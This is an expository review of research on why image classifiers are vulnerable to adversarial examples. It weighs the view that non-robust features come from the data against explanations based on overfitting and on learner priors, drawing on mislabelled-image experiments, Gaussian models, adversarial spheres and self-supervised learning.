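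Random guessing, which would score one in nine, is too low a baseline for the Restricted ImageNet results because dogs account for 118 of the 203 original ImageNet classes in the subset. If the test images keep those proportions, a classifier that always answered "dog" would score about 58%. The fixed-target score of 64.4% is still surprising, because no dog image in the training set is labelled "dog", but it could come largely from one group. The CIFAR-10 scores are easier to interpret because its ten classes are equal in size.

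These results count against the view that adversarial perturbations exploit only accidents of the training sample. A network that overfits may rely on a pattern that matches the labels in its training images only by chance. An attacker could exploit that pattern, but a second network that learned it from the perturbed images would do no better than chance on new photographs. Tanay and Griffin proposed in 2016 that overfitting causes adversarial examples, and Ilyas and colleagues cite the mislabelled-image experiment as evidence against that proposal.

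### Why fixed targets are the stronger test

The random-target result has a loophole, because robust features alone could produce it. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a single feature that is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs. An attack with a budget of 0.1 cannot change the feature's sign, so the feature is robust. Random relabelling removes its correlation with the label, but the attack then shifts it by 0.1 towards the new label, so on average it is slightly higher in images labelled "cat" than in images labelled "dog". A network that learns this faint correlation will classify every ordinary cat and dog correctly using only a robust feature.

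Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, showed that this happens in practice. He estimated that robust features could explain at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy reached after training on random targets.

Fixed targets close the loophole. If every cat is relabelled "dog" and every dog "cat", the feature in the example only changes from 1 to 0.9 in images now labelled "dog", and from −1 to −0.9 in images now labelled "cat". The feature still predicts the assigned label perfectly, but a network that relies on it learns to swap the two classes and will get every ordinary test image wrong. Robust features can therefore only lower test accuracy, so the 43.7% accuracy must come from something else that outweighs them.

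The same reasoning rules out Goh's mixed features as an explanation of the experiment. An attack on such a feature changes only its useless part. The useful part is robust and still indicates the original class, so a network trained on the mislabelled images would associate that part with the wrong label and do badly on the test. Goh acknowledges that the experiment distinguishes the two kinds of feature, even though the definitions don't.

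In a further control to test which features the new networks had learned, Ilyas and colleagues rescored them on the test images, counting the next class on the list as correct. A network that had learned robust features from the fixed-target images should do well on this shifted test. The researchers also made a version of the dataset by perturbing the images against an adversarially trained network. These perturbations should leave the non-robust features largely unchanged.

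| Network used to make the fixed-target images | Accuracy with correct labels | Accuracy with shifted labels |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 43.7% | 16.2% |
| Adversarially trained | 5.8% | 65.5% |

The new network learned the shifted labels, as a person would, when the perturbations came from the adversarially trained network. When they came from the ordinary network, the new network gave the correct class almost three times as often as the shifted one.

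In the fixed-target images, two kinds of rule fit the training labels equally well. One identifies the visible object and shifts its class by one, and the other uses the fine perturbation. The network leaned towards the second, which no person would choose, and this is evidence about its prior. Engstrom and colleagues say that the dataset measures a model's preference between robust and non-robust features. However, the attack makes the non-robust features of the target class unusually strong, so the preference may be weaker in ordinary photographs.

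### Learning and transfer across architectures

The data account holds that adversarial examples transfer between networks because the networks learn the same non-robust features. If so, an architecture that readily learns a given network's non-robust features should also be easy to fool with that network's adversarial examples.

Ilyas and colleagues tested this with five architectures. They made a fixed-target dataset with a ResNet-50, a widely used deep network for images, and trained each architecture on it. They also trained each architecture on the original images and measured how often adversarial examples made for the ResNet-50 fooled it. The architectures that learned more from the mislabelled images were also fooled more often. The same pattern appeared when they counted an attack as successful only if it produced the intended wrong class.

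Nakkiran (2019), in the critique *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed adversarial examples that do not transfer, and a new network could not learn to classify ordinary images from them. Engstrom and colleagues added this dataset to the plot and found that it fell on the same trend.

Mądry takes the plot to show that features are a property of datasets, not models, so different models will tend to use the same ones. The agreement between architectures supports this view. But the plot shows a trend only because some architectures learned more than others when trained on the same mislabelled images. Something in the architecture, or in how it interacts with training, must determine how much of the available signal a network picks up. Similar priors would produce the same trend, since an architecture biased towards the same functions as a ResNet-50 should both learn more from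 its perturbations and share more of its mistakes. Five architectures are also too few to show how far the relationship extends.

### The Gaussian model

To analyse non-robust features exactly, Ilyas and colleagues turned to a task with two classes, each a cloud of points with a normal distribution. The cloud for label y has its centre at yμ, and both clouds have the same covariance matrix Σ, which records how widely the points spread in each direction. A learner that estimates μ and Σ by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that make the data most probable, classifies a point x by the sign of

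xᵀ Σ⁻¹ μ.

The factor Σ⁻¹ gives more weight to directions in which the clouds are narrow, since a small difference there is informative. It also defines the Mahalanobis distance, which measures a change in units of the data's natural spread in that direction. An attacker's L2 budget treats all directions equally. A change in a narrow direction can therefore be small in L2 distance but very large in Mahalanobis distance, and these narrow directions are this model's non-robust features.

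One theorem makes the mismatch exact. It replaces the fixed budget with a penalty on the size of the perturbation, weighted by a constant C. In d dimensions, the attack then raises the loss of the ordinary classifier by

tr[ ( I + (CΣ − I)⁻¹ )² ] − d,

where I is the identity matrix and tr adds up the diagonal entries. For a fixed total variance, this is smallest when the clouds spread equally in every direction, so that the two ways of measuring distance agree. With two directions and C = 2, variances of 1 and 1 give an increase of 6, while variances of 1.4 and 0.6 give about 36.

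A second theorem describes what adversarial training does. The learner still finds the true centre μ, but it replaces Σ with

½Σ + (1/λ) I + √( (1/λ) Σ + ¼Σ² ),

where λ falls as the budget grows. The added multiple of I makes the narrow directions look wider than they are, so the classifier trusts them less.

For example, suppose one feature has a mean of ±1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and another has a mean of ±0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.04. The second is more accurate on its own (99.4% against 97.7%), but a much smaller change reverses its sign.

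| | Ordinary training | Adversarial training, 1/λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights on the two features | 4 and 62.5 | 2.34 and 0.88 |
| Ordinary accuracy | 99.9% | 98.1% |
| L2 change that flips a point at the centre of its class | 0.16 | 0.97 |
| Angle between the weights and the line joining the class centres | 81° | 15° |

The last row illustrates a third theorem, that adversarial training can bring the classifier's gradient closer to the line from one class to the other. This could explain why, as Tsipras and colleagues observed, the pixels that most affect the loss follow edges and other visible parts of the object in adversarially trained image networks but look like noise in ordinary ones.

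Ilyas and colleagues conclude from the model that adversarial training is best viewed as enforcing a prior over features. The size of the perturbation budget sets how much weight the prior gets relative to the data. Tsipras and colleagues had similarly described the set of allowed perturbations as encoding a prior for human perception. Both teams trace adversarial vulnerability to the data and say that a prior can fix it.

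Ilyas and colleagues also describe a variant that is closer to the prior account. In it, some classifiers are perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, but training with any standard loss still produces a fragile one, because a non-robust feature is predictive and nothing discourages its use. Only adversarial training finds the robust solution. Unlike in the task of Tsipras and colleagues, a classifier can be robust here without losing accuracy, so the fragility reflects which function training selects from those that fit equally well.

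### The authors' claims and disclaimers

In their conference paper, Ilyas and colleagues call adversarial vulnerability "a direct result of sensitivity to well-generalizing features in the data". That wording and the paper's title suggest that the data fully explain the vulnerability. A footnote makes the narrower claim that useful non-robust features are enough to keep networks vulnerable unless training explicitly prevents their use.

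Engstrom and colleagues, replying to comments on the paper, draw three conclusions from the experiments. First, standard attacks work at least partly by reversing features that help to classify new images, so fixing defects such as overfitting will not make networks robust. Second, networks can reach good accuracy from training data that seems meaningless to people. Third, no component of ordinary training, such as the optimiser or the architecture, produces vulnerability on every dataset, because networks with all the usual components became fairly robust when trained on the robust dataset.

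They also list two claims they did not intend to make. The first is that adversarial examples cannot be bugs. They accept that overfitting and other defects can produce adversarial examples, and regard Nakkiran's construction as a demonstration of this. The second is that adversarial examples are purely a result of the dataset. They write that the presence of a useful non-robust feature does not guarantee that every model will learn it, and that perhaps only certain architectures can learn the features responsible.

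## Challenges to the mislabelled-image experiment

Engstrom and colleagues made those disclaimers in August 2019, when the online journal *Distill* published six comments on the paper with a reply to each. Some commenters doubted that the new network's accuracy was good evidence of non-robust features. Nakkiran accepted this evidence for the standard attack, but looked for other adversarial examples, and a whole dataset, that non-robust features don't explain.

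### Faint robust features

Goh measured how much accuracy a classifier could get from robust features alone. He used the ten weighted sums of pixels, one per class, that a robust linear model computes for CIFAR-10. He chose weighted sums because their worst perturbation is easy to calculate, which let him prove the features were robust, and he used an L2 budget of 0.25. He then trained a linear classifier on only those ten numbers for each mislabelled image and tested it on ordinary photographs.

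After training on random targets, the classifier scored 23.5%. Goh compared this with 88% for a full network and called it a weak lower bound, since features from a robust deep network might do better. Guessing scores 10%, so only 13.5 points are evidence of leakage. The 88% also needs adjusting, because it matches the figure Ilyas and colleagues give for Restricted ImageNet, while their figure for CIFAR-10, the dataset Goh used, is 63.3%. Relative to 63.3%, the classifier's ten simple features recover about a quarter of the accuracy above chance.

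The same classifier scored 6.81% after training on fixed targets, worse than guessing, as expected when robust features point to the shifted labels. Goh concluded that non-robust features plausibly account for most of a full network's 44% accuracy on this set. Engstrom and colleagues called his concern valid and said it was a main reason for building the fixed-target set.

### Copying a network through its mistakes

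Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, proposed instead that the new network learns from the mislabelled images because it is partly copying the network that made them. Training one network on another's outputs is called distillation, and Wallace argued that it works even when all the outputs are wrong.

To show this, Wallace left out the perturbations. He trained a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of the ResNet-50, for two passes through CIFAR-10, after which it classified 63.1% of test images correctly. He used it to label all 50,000 training images and kept only the 18,768 it got wrong, with its wrong answers as labels. A new ResNet-18 trained on these unaltered images scored 49.7% on the ordinary test set. In another experiment, he used a network trained on handwritten digits to label pictures of clothes, so a dress might be labelled "8". A new network trained only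 on these pictures and labels recognised 91.04% of real digits.

Engstrom and colleagues agreed that the experiment was a form of distillation but did not think this undermined their conclusion. Their experiment works even when the two networks have different architectures, so the new network must be copying features rather than weights, and these features would not help with new photographs unless they were useful. They suggested that Wallace's first network might have labelled a horse on grass "frog" because frogs often appear against green. A new network that learns from this mistake to associate green with frogs will do better on real frogs. Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher who reviewed the exchange, agreed with them on both points. He thought that distillation from wrong labels works because the labels teach the new network the old one's features.

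Wallace's smallest example shows that copying can also happen without useful features. He scattered 32 points at random over a square, gave each a random label and trained a small network to fit them all. A second network, trained on adversarial examples made for the first, classified 23 of the original points correctly. Random guessing would do at least that well about one time in a hundred. Since the labels were random, there was no pattern to learn, so the second network can only have recovered part of the first one's decision boundary. However, Wallace tested the second network on the points that the first had memorised, whereas Ilyas and colleagues tested on new photographs.

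The fixed-target result is therefore still evidence that the perturbations carry something useful. But they carry information about the function the first network learned, which depends on its prior as well as on the data. A similar prior should help a second network recover that function.

### Why the copying works

Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, analysed the process mathematically. They considered a network with one hidden layer and two classes, and assumed that the training images are nearly orthogonal, meaning that the products of any two images' pixel values add up to almost zero. By an earlier theorem, the decision boundary of such a network becomes linear after long enough training. The network then labels an image z by the sign of

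Σ λₙ yₙ (xₙ · z),

where the xₙ are the training images, the yₙ are their labels (+1 or −1) and the λₙ are positive weights.

The most effective attack on this boundary moves an image in the direction u or the opposite direction, where u is the sum Σ λₙ yₙ xₙ rescaled to length 1. Every such perturbation is therefore a small weighted sum of all the training images, with one class added and the other subtracted.

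Let tₙ be the target label for image n. The perturbed image is xₙ + ε tₙ u, and a new network trained on these images with the target labels returns the sign of

Σ λ′ₙ tₙ (xₙ · z) + ε (Σ λ′ₙ) (u · z),

where the λ′ₙ are its own positive weights. The first term comes from the visible images with their wrong labels. The second is a multiple of the original classifier. It builds up steadily because each label matches the direction of its perturbation, so tₙ × tₙ is always 1. With random targets, the contributions to the first term mostly cancel, and for a typical test image the second term's advantage grows with the square root of the number of training images. The new network then agrees with the original except on inputs that strongly resemble a few particular training images.

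Fixed targets are harder to explain. Suppose that there are N exactly orthogonal images, each of length √d, where d is the number of pixel values, and that the experimenter swaps the two labels. The first term no longer cancels. It becomes the original classifier with its sign reversed, and the two terms combine into a positive multiple of

(ε − √(d/N)) (u · z).

The new network copies the original only if the budget is larger than √(d/N), but the theorem holds only for budgets up to about that size. Kumano and colleagues address swapped labels in an appendix by assuming that ordinary classifiers focus on non-robust features. Their theory thus explains the random-target result, but its explanation of the fixed-target result relies on much of what the data account is meant to establish.

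A second paper by the same team, *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2024), drops the assumption of orthogonality. The data can have any distribution, and the attack is an ordinary one-step gradient attack. The network must be very wide, so that its weights barely change during training. Each perturbation is again close to a weighted sum of the training images. The new network classifies an input the same way as the original if simplified versions of the two classifiers agree on it and it is far enough from both of their decision boundaries.

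A theorem that covers any distribution also covers data with random labels, from which the first network has learned nothing true. The second paper therefore supports Wallace's claim that copying is a general process, but only accuracy on new images can show that the copied function reflects a real pattern in photographs.

### Perturbations that do not transfer

Nakkiran set out to make adversarial examples that contain no useful features. When the standard attack pushes a photograph of a dog towards "plane", he suggested, it may make the picture bluer, because planes usually appear against the sky. Other networks would respond to the same cue. To avoid shared cues, he trained ten more ResNet-18s from fresh random weights and had the attack minimise

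L(f, x, t) + average of L(fᵢ, x, y),

where f is the network under attack, t is the target class, y is the correct class and the fᵢ are the ten other networks. A successful perturbation fools f while the others still give the correct label.

He tested the perturbations on an eleventh network, then used them to repeat the fixed-target experiment. The perturbation budgets were 8/255 in L-infinity and 2.5 in L2. In the table, an attack counts as transferring if the eleventh network also returns the target class. The last column instead counts the next class on the list as correct.

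| Attack | Fools f | Transfers | Accuracy after retraining, correct labels | Accuracy after retraining, shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, L-infinity | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, L-infinity | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Standard, L2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, L2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Nakkiran's attack fools the network it targets almost every time but hardly ever fools another network. A network trained on the resulting images learns the shifted labels, as a person trained on them would. So for almost any photograph, an attacker can exploit either something networks share or a quirk of one network.

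The quirks fit the error account best. The networks had the same architecture and training data but different random starting weights, so a perturbation that fools only one of them does not exploit a pattern they all learned. The prior may still explain why a network trained this way has so many quirks.

Nakkiran takes the failed retraining as a sign that his perturbations contain no features to learn from. But the second part of his formula rewards any change that raises the other ten networks' confidence in the correct class. His perturbations may therefore strengthen features of the original class, which would make the shifted labels easier to learn.

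His results for the standard attack also complicate the original finding. With the L-infinity budget, the retrained network did better on the shifted labels than on the correct ones, so it relied more on the visible object than on the perturbation. Engstrom and colleagues reply that their own networks relied more on the perturbation. The preference for non-robust features evidently depends on details such as the budget and the type of attack.

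Engstrom and colleagues did not think the result threatened their main claim, which requires only that some adversarial examples exploit useful features. They took the failed retraining as support for their link between transfer and learning. They also argued, against Wallace, that agreement with a network's labels is not enough for distillation. The network under attack agrees with the labels of Nakkiran's images, just as in the original experiment, yet training on those images does not produce a copy of it.

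### Black and white squares

Nakkiran also built a dataset that he argued has no non-robust features under any reasonable definition that depends only on the data. Each image is the size of a CIFAR-10 photograph and is either all black (−1) or all white (+1), with random noise of up to 0.1 added to every value. The dataset gives 10% of the images the wrong label. A linear classifier that uses overall brightness identifies the colour correctly even if an attacker can change every value by 0.9.

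Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these images until it matched 99.9% of the training labels. A change of just 0.01 per value could then flip its answer on almost every test image. When he stopped training after one pass through the data, the network was robust.

About 1,000 of the training images have the wrong label, so a rule based on brightness can match at most about 90% of the labels. To do better, the network must tell the mislabelled black squares from the other black squares, and only the pixel noise distinguishes them. Nakkiran argues that the network learns the correct boundary early and later becomes very sensitive to small differences to fit the wrong labels. The effect requires both the wrong labels and the pixel noise.

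This experiment clearly supports the error account, since the vulnerability comes from overfitting to label noise and early stopping prevents it, but a simple calculation shows that the prior contributes too. Because of the pixel noise, two squares of the same colour are typically about 4.5 apart in Euclidean distance, while changing all 3,072 values by 0.01 moves an image only 0.55. Consider a function that classifies by brightness except within a distance of 1 from each mislabelled training image, where it returns the wrong label. This function fits every training label, and changing each value by 0.01 would almost never alter its answer on a new image. The network therefore learned a fragile solution even though a robust one would have fit the training data perfectly.

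Engstrom and colleagues cite the squares as support for their view, because ordinary training can produce robust networks on that dataset, as it can on their own robust dataset. Shah doubted that the example applies well to photographs. He argued that networks trained on large, varied datasets for natural tasks do not usually overfit in this way but are still vulnerable to adversarial examples.

### Concentric spheres

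In the squares example, the errors begin with wrong labels. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) studies a task with no label noise. The classifier must identify which of two concentric spheres a point lies on. The spheres are in 500 dimensions and have radii of 1 and 1.3. Measuring the point's distance from the centre solves the task perfectly.

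"Adversarial Spheres" describes a network with two hidden layers trained to tell which of two concentric spheres a point lies on. After training on 50 million points, the network made no errors on 20 million test points. A search by gradient steps then found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from points on the inner sphere. The steps kept each point on its own sphere, so the correct label could not change. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on the inner sphere were 1.25 apart. The same search found no errors when the network was trained in fewer than 100 dimensions.

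A simpler network shows how such errors can be both rare and close. Its only non-linear operation is squaring, and it classifies a point by comparing

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + ... + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀²

with 1, where the zᵢ are the point's coordinates after a rotation. It is perfect if and only if every α lies between 1/1.3², or about 0.59, and 1. Suppose instead that half the coefficients are 1.1 and half are 0.5. A random point on the inner sphere has its length spread over all 500 directions, so the sum comes out near the average of 0.8, and the answer is right. An attacker moves the point along the sphere towards the directions with coefficients of 1.1, until the sum exceeds 1. Gilmer and colleagues trained this network on a million points and found that most of its coefficients were out of range, although it made no errors on 20 million test points.

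They also proved that on these spheres even a very low error rate puts an error close to most points, whatever the model. In n dimensions, if a fraction μ of the inner sphere is misclassified, the average distance to the nearest error can be at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n,

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. In 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1% gives a distance of about 0.10, and one error in a million gives only about 0.21. When Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks with three architectures, the distances they measured were all close to this limit.

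*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) describes the spheres as proof that adversarial examples exist "even for an optimal classifier", but the theorem applies only to classifiers that make some errors. A perfect classifier exists, and the squaring network became one when it trained on 50 million points instead of a million, as the error account predicts. The network with two hidden layers trained on just as many points and still made errors, so architecture also matters, as the prior account predicts.

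Two further results support the prior account. Gilmer and colleagues started the squaring network from a solution that was correct everywhere and continued training. The average loss fell, but within 1,000 steps the attack could find errors again, so training had made the network less robust. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a different learner that should be almost perfectly robust on the spheres after a modest amount of data. It connects any two points within a distance slightly above √2. Points on the inner sphere are nearly all about √2 apart, so they form one large cluster, while points on the outer sphere are about 1.84 apart and remain isolated.

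The spheres are a less clear counterexample to the data account than the squares. A single squared coordinate has a correlation of about 0.17 with the label, and a small change can reverse that correlation, so the coordinate meets Ilyas and colleagues' definition of a useful, non-robust feature. But no small change can reverse the correlations of all 500 squared coordinates at once, and a classifier that weights them equally is robust.

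Real images are less evenly spread than points on a sphere. For handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1% of the images and lies an average distance of 6.59 from them. An actual convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of 1.3. The geometry of the digits would therefore allow much more robustness at the same accuracy, so something else must explain why the network's errors are so close to the images.

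### Adversarial examples as distribution shift

In the *Distill* discussion, Justin Gilmer and Dan Hendrycks argued that Ilyas and colleagues had found a special case of a familiar principle. Networks rely on superficial correlations that hold in the training data and in test data of the same kind, and they fail when the data change. An adversarial attack is the most harmful such change within a small size limit. They also pointed out that adversarial training can make networks more vulnerable to other changes. In one comparison, it lowered accuracy on images with simulated fog from 85.7% to 55.3%.

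In their reply, Engstrom and colleagues agreed that perturbations within a norm budget are a very small part of what networks should withstand, but disagreed that the explanation was already familiar. They said most researchers had treated sensitivity to noise as a flaw that better models would overcome, not as a result of useful features.

The principle is compatible with both the data account and the prior account. The correlations are real properties of the data, as the data account requires, but calling them superficial assumes a standard for which correlations a learner should use. The fog result also suggests that a prior chosen to resist small pixel changes need not resemble a person's prior.

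## Whether non-robust features belong to the data or to the learner

When Nakkiran built his black and white squares, he rejected Ilyas and colleagues' definition of a non-robust feature because he considered it vacuous. He argued that every distribution has non-robust features under that definition, so finding some in photographs reveals nothing particular to photographs. He added that for every robust feature, there is a non-robust one that agrees with it on all the data. If so, whether the data contain a non-robust feature depends on which functions one considers, which is a fact about the learner.

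### A robust feature and its twin

A tiny dataset is enough to show the problem. Each image has two values. The first equals the label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the second is always 0. Consider the features

f(x) = x₁ and g(x) = x₁ − 20x₂.

Since x₂ is 0 in every image, f and g always agree on the data, and each has a correlation of 1 with the label. If an attacker can change each value by up to 0.1, the worst change to an image with label +1 lowers x₁ to 0.9 and raises x₂ to 0.1. Then f falls to 0.9 and g falls to −1.1. No amount of data could distinguish f from g, yet by the definition f is robustly useful and g is a useful, non-robust feature.

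The same construction works for photographs. For any robust feature of CIFAR-10, we can define a twin that equals the feature when every pixel value is an exact multiple of 1/255, as in all stored images, and has the opposite sign otherwise. The twin is as useful as the original, but changing one pixel by half a brightness step reverses its sign. For continuous data, the twin can reverse its sign on a set that has probability zero under the data distribution but contains a point within the attacker's reach of every image.

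No ordinary network would learn the half-step twin. But we can only exclude it by saying what kinds of function a learner is likely to pick, which is a claim about the learner's prior.

### Narrower definitions

Allowing only linear features removes the half-step twin but not g, which is linear. A limit on how steeply a feature may change could exclude g, which can change by 21 per unit of L-infinity budget, and keep f, which can change by only 1. But genuine fragile patterns are steep too. In the artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues, the average of the 3,000 weak features changes by about 17 per unit, and any limit that allows this average also allows some twin. A limit of 18, for example, would exclude g but admit x₁ − 15x₂, whose correlation with the label falls to about −0.76 under that task's budget of 0.11.

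One could instead count a fragile pattern only if it adds information about the label that the robust features lack. This rule excludes all twins, because a twin adds nothing to its original, and it excludes the mixtures that Goh built from a robust, useful input and a fragile, useless one. It keeps the weak features of Tsipras and colleagues, which together predict the label better than the strong feature does. However, it also excludes the 3,000 small coordinates that made the minimum-L2 classifier fragile in the earlier example of two classifiers that fit the same data, because the large coordinate there already determines the label.

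*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) avoids the problem by building synthetic data from a list of features. The robust features have large amplitude, and the non-robust ones have small amplitude and are more numerous. On this approach g is not a feature, because the data never vary along x₂. The paper describes its version as an approximation. It works only because the experimenters wrote the list, and nobody has such a list for photographs. The main directions in which photographs vary could serve as a substitute, but Goh found no single direction that was both useful and fragile. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* states that the relevant features are "features of the data", but it keeps the condition that they correlate with the label, and g meets that condition perfectly. Goh considered it an open problem to find a short definition that separates real non-robust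 features from mixtures.

The objection weakens the definition more than it weakens the experiments. A network trained on mislabelled adversarial images can classify new photographs, and an arbitrary twin would not help it do so. The experiments therefore identify a narrower class, the fragile patterns that ordinary training finds. They do not show whether a different kind of learner would also find these patterns.

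### Learning without labels

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* using three self-supervised methods, which train networks on images alone. In contrastive learning, a network learns to give similar internal representations to differently altered copies of the same picture. In masked image modelling, it learns to fill in hidden patches. A diffusion model learns to remove random noise added to the images.

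Li and colleagues reasoned that a truly useful feature, like the ones people use, should help under all of these methods. Usefulness under one method is weaker evidence, because a network can also learn a backdoor, a meaningless pattern that someone plants in the training images to trigger a chosen label.

1. Filter the training images through an ordinary supervised network, as Ilyas and colleagues did for their non-robust dataset, but keep each change within an L2 norm of 0.5. A person still sees the random starting image, while the label is that of the image being filtered.
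2. Train an encoder, a network that turns an image into a list of features, on the resulting images with one of the self-supervised methods.
3. Freeze the encoder, train a linear classifier on its features using the labels from step 1, and test the two together on ordinary images.

They also made a robust dataset, using an adversarially trained network as the filter and setting no limit on how much each image could change. The table gives the accuracy after training on each dataset as a fraction of the same method's accuracy with the original images. Tiny-ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes.

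| Dataset | Supervised | Contrastive | Masked | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, robust | 0.880 | 0.791 | 0.896 | 0.831 |
| CIFAR-10, non-robust | 0.914 | 0.433 | 0.307 | 0.512 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, robust | 0.880 | 0.775 | 0.691 | 0.861 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, non-robust | 0.645 | 0.074 | 0.134 | 0.141 |

When trained on the non-robust CIFAR-10 images, the supervised network keeps 91% of its usual accuracy, and the self-supervised methods keep between 31% and 51%. On Tiny-ImageNet, the self-supervised methods keep 14% or less. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training and carry little generally useful information.

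They then reversed the test. For each self-supervised model, they made non-robust images, starting from random noise, and trained all four kinds of learner on them. The accuracies below are for CIFAR-10, where guessing scores 10%.

| Images made for | Supervised | Contrastive | Masked | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive model | 18.7% | 60.0% | 10.1% | 13.7% |
| Masked model | 12.0% | 21.7% | 22.2% | 15.5% |
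| Diffusion model | 14.1% | 14.1% | 18.1% | 31.1% |

Each method learns best from images made for its own kind of model, although the masked learner beats the contrastive one by only half a point on images made for the masked model.

Adversarial examples followed the same pattern, transferring well among three supervised networks with different architectures but poorly between training methods, even when the supervised and contrastive networks had the same architecture. But the size of the gap depends on the attack. An attack on the contrastive training objective lowered classification accuracy only from 78.5% to 70.3%. A simplified version, which just pushed the network's representation of the perturbed image away from that of the original, lowered it to 33.2%, and an attack on classification itself lowered it to 0.8%. Li and colleagues accept that the distinction between training methods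 "is not absolute".

### How the data account can answer

The comparison with backdoors is weak. A backdoor works because someone plants the same pattern in the training and test images. Nobody altered the test photographs in these experiments, so a network can score above chance on them only if it has learned patterns that occur in ordinary photographs. Those patterns are in the data, though it may still be fair to call them shortcuts.

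The ratios also make the accuracies look worse than they are. If the contrastive model normally labels 78.5% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, a ratio of 0.433 corresponds to an accuracy of about 34%, more than three times the 10% expected from guessing.

Another reply is that the non-robust images gave the encoders only a faint signal to learn from. They look like ordinary photographs, and the change in each averages about 0.009 per pixel value, or a little over two steps of brightness. A masked or diffusion model trains to predict pixels or noise, and a pattern this faint barely affects its error. A contrastive encoder can recognise altered copies of a picture by the visible object. None of these encoders is trained on the labels, which would make the faint pattern useful to keep, and the linear classifier can use only what the encoder has kept. The robust images have a large advantage because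 Li and colleagues put no limit on the change, so the visible content matches the label. The gap between the two datasets therefore partly reflects the difference in signal strength.

This reply does not cover the reversed test. A supervised network sees the labels, yet it reached only 18.7% accuracy on images from which a contrastive learner reached 60.0%. Starting from photographs instead of noise gave similar results, with 22.2% for the supervised network and 41.8% for the contrastive one. The images contain a fragile signal that predicts the class, and a supervised network mostly fails to pick it up. A defender of the data account has to rely on a point that Engstrom and colleagues conceded in 2019, that a non-robust feature can be useful without every model learning it. That position is reasonable, but it means the learner determines which of the available patterns make a network vulnerable.

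The results also do not isolate the prior. Predicting missing patches is a different problem from predicting labels, so the two learners are not choosing among functions that fit the same data equally well. The masked and diffusion models also have different architectures from the supervised network. The contrastive comparison is better controlled because both models are ResNets, but their objectives still differ.

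### Robustness that does not carry over

Li and colleagues also tested the other half of the original argument, that ordinary training on a robust dataset gives a robust network. In the published version, they reported that a supervised network trained on such a dataset classified only 3.65% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, with an L2 budget of 0.5. They concluded that the extracted "robust features" were not robust at all. In a later revision, they reported 18.93% for the same test, not far below the 21.85% that Ilyas and colleagues had reported, and described the result as "limited robustness". Training details matter a great deal here, and in one comparison, adding random flips and crops of the training images raised robust accuracy from 8.24% to 19.49%.

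The self-supervised results held up after the revision. Against attacks with an L-infinity budget of 4/255, encoders trained without labels on a robust dataset were between 0.2% and 2.7% accurate, about the same as encoders trained on the original images. In its pure form, the data account predicts that ordinary training will produce robust models once the non-robust features are removed. But the filter used to make the robust dataset keeps the features that one adversarially trained network uses. The results suggest that other learners find fragile patterns in the filtered images that this network does not use.

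### Fragile parts of recognisable objects

Li and colleagues regard non-robust features as close to meaningless. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, proposed that many non-robust features respond to small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. These features are fragile because small parts are easy to alter, but they belong to the same objects as the robust features. Springer and colleagues call them entangled, and contrast them with features that respond to accidental patterns in the dataset unrelated to the object.

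To test whether robust and non-robust features are entangled, they trained networks on mislabelled adversarial images, so that the networks would rely on non-robust features. They tested these networks on photographs filtered through an adversarially trained network, which should leave only robust features to predict the class. If the two kinds of feature were unrelated, the networks could only guess. ImageNet-9 is a small-image version of the nine-class dataset that Ilyas and colleagues used. The filter's budget is the size of the L2 perturbation that the filtering network was trained to resist.

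| Test images | CIFAR-10, random targets | CIFAR-10, fixed targets | ImageNet-9, random targets | ImageNet-9, fixed targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 46.8% | 21.9% | 49.2% | 38.3% |
| Filtered, budget 1/16 | 23.3% | 11.1% | 24.3% | 23.2% |
| Filtered, budget 1/4 | 22.1% | 12.8% | 24.6% | 21.8% |
| Filtered, budget 1/2 | 23.4% | 14.3% | 28.6% | 24.4% |
| Filtered, budget 1 | 21.4% | 13.2% | 31.4% | 23.7% |
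| Guessing | 10% | 10% | 11.1% | 11.1% |

The random-target scores could come from faint robust features, as Goh had warned, so the fixed-target scores matter more. The fixed-target networks score about twice chance on ImageNet-9 and one to four points above chance on CIFAR-10. Springer and colleagues treat these scores as a lower bound because robust features can only reduce them.

This is modest evidence of entanglement. The filter is imperfect, especially at small budgets. A network that resists changes of 1/16 may still rely on patterns that a change of 1/2 would reverse, so the filtered photographs may contain some of these fragile patterns. The basic effect was also weaker than before, as the fixed-target network scored only half as high on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs as the one Ilyas and colleagues had trained.

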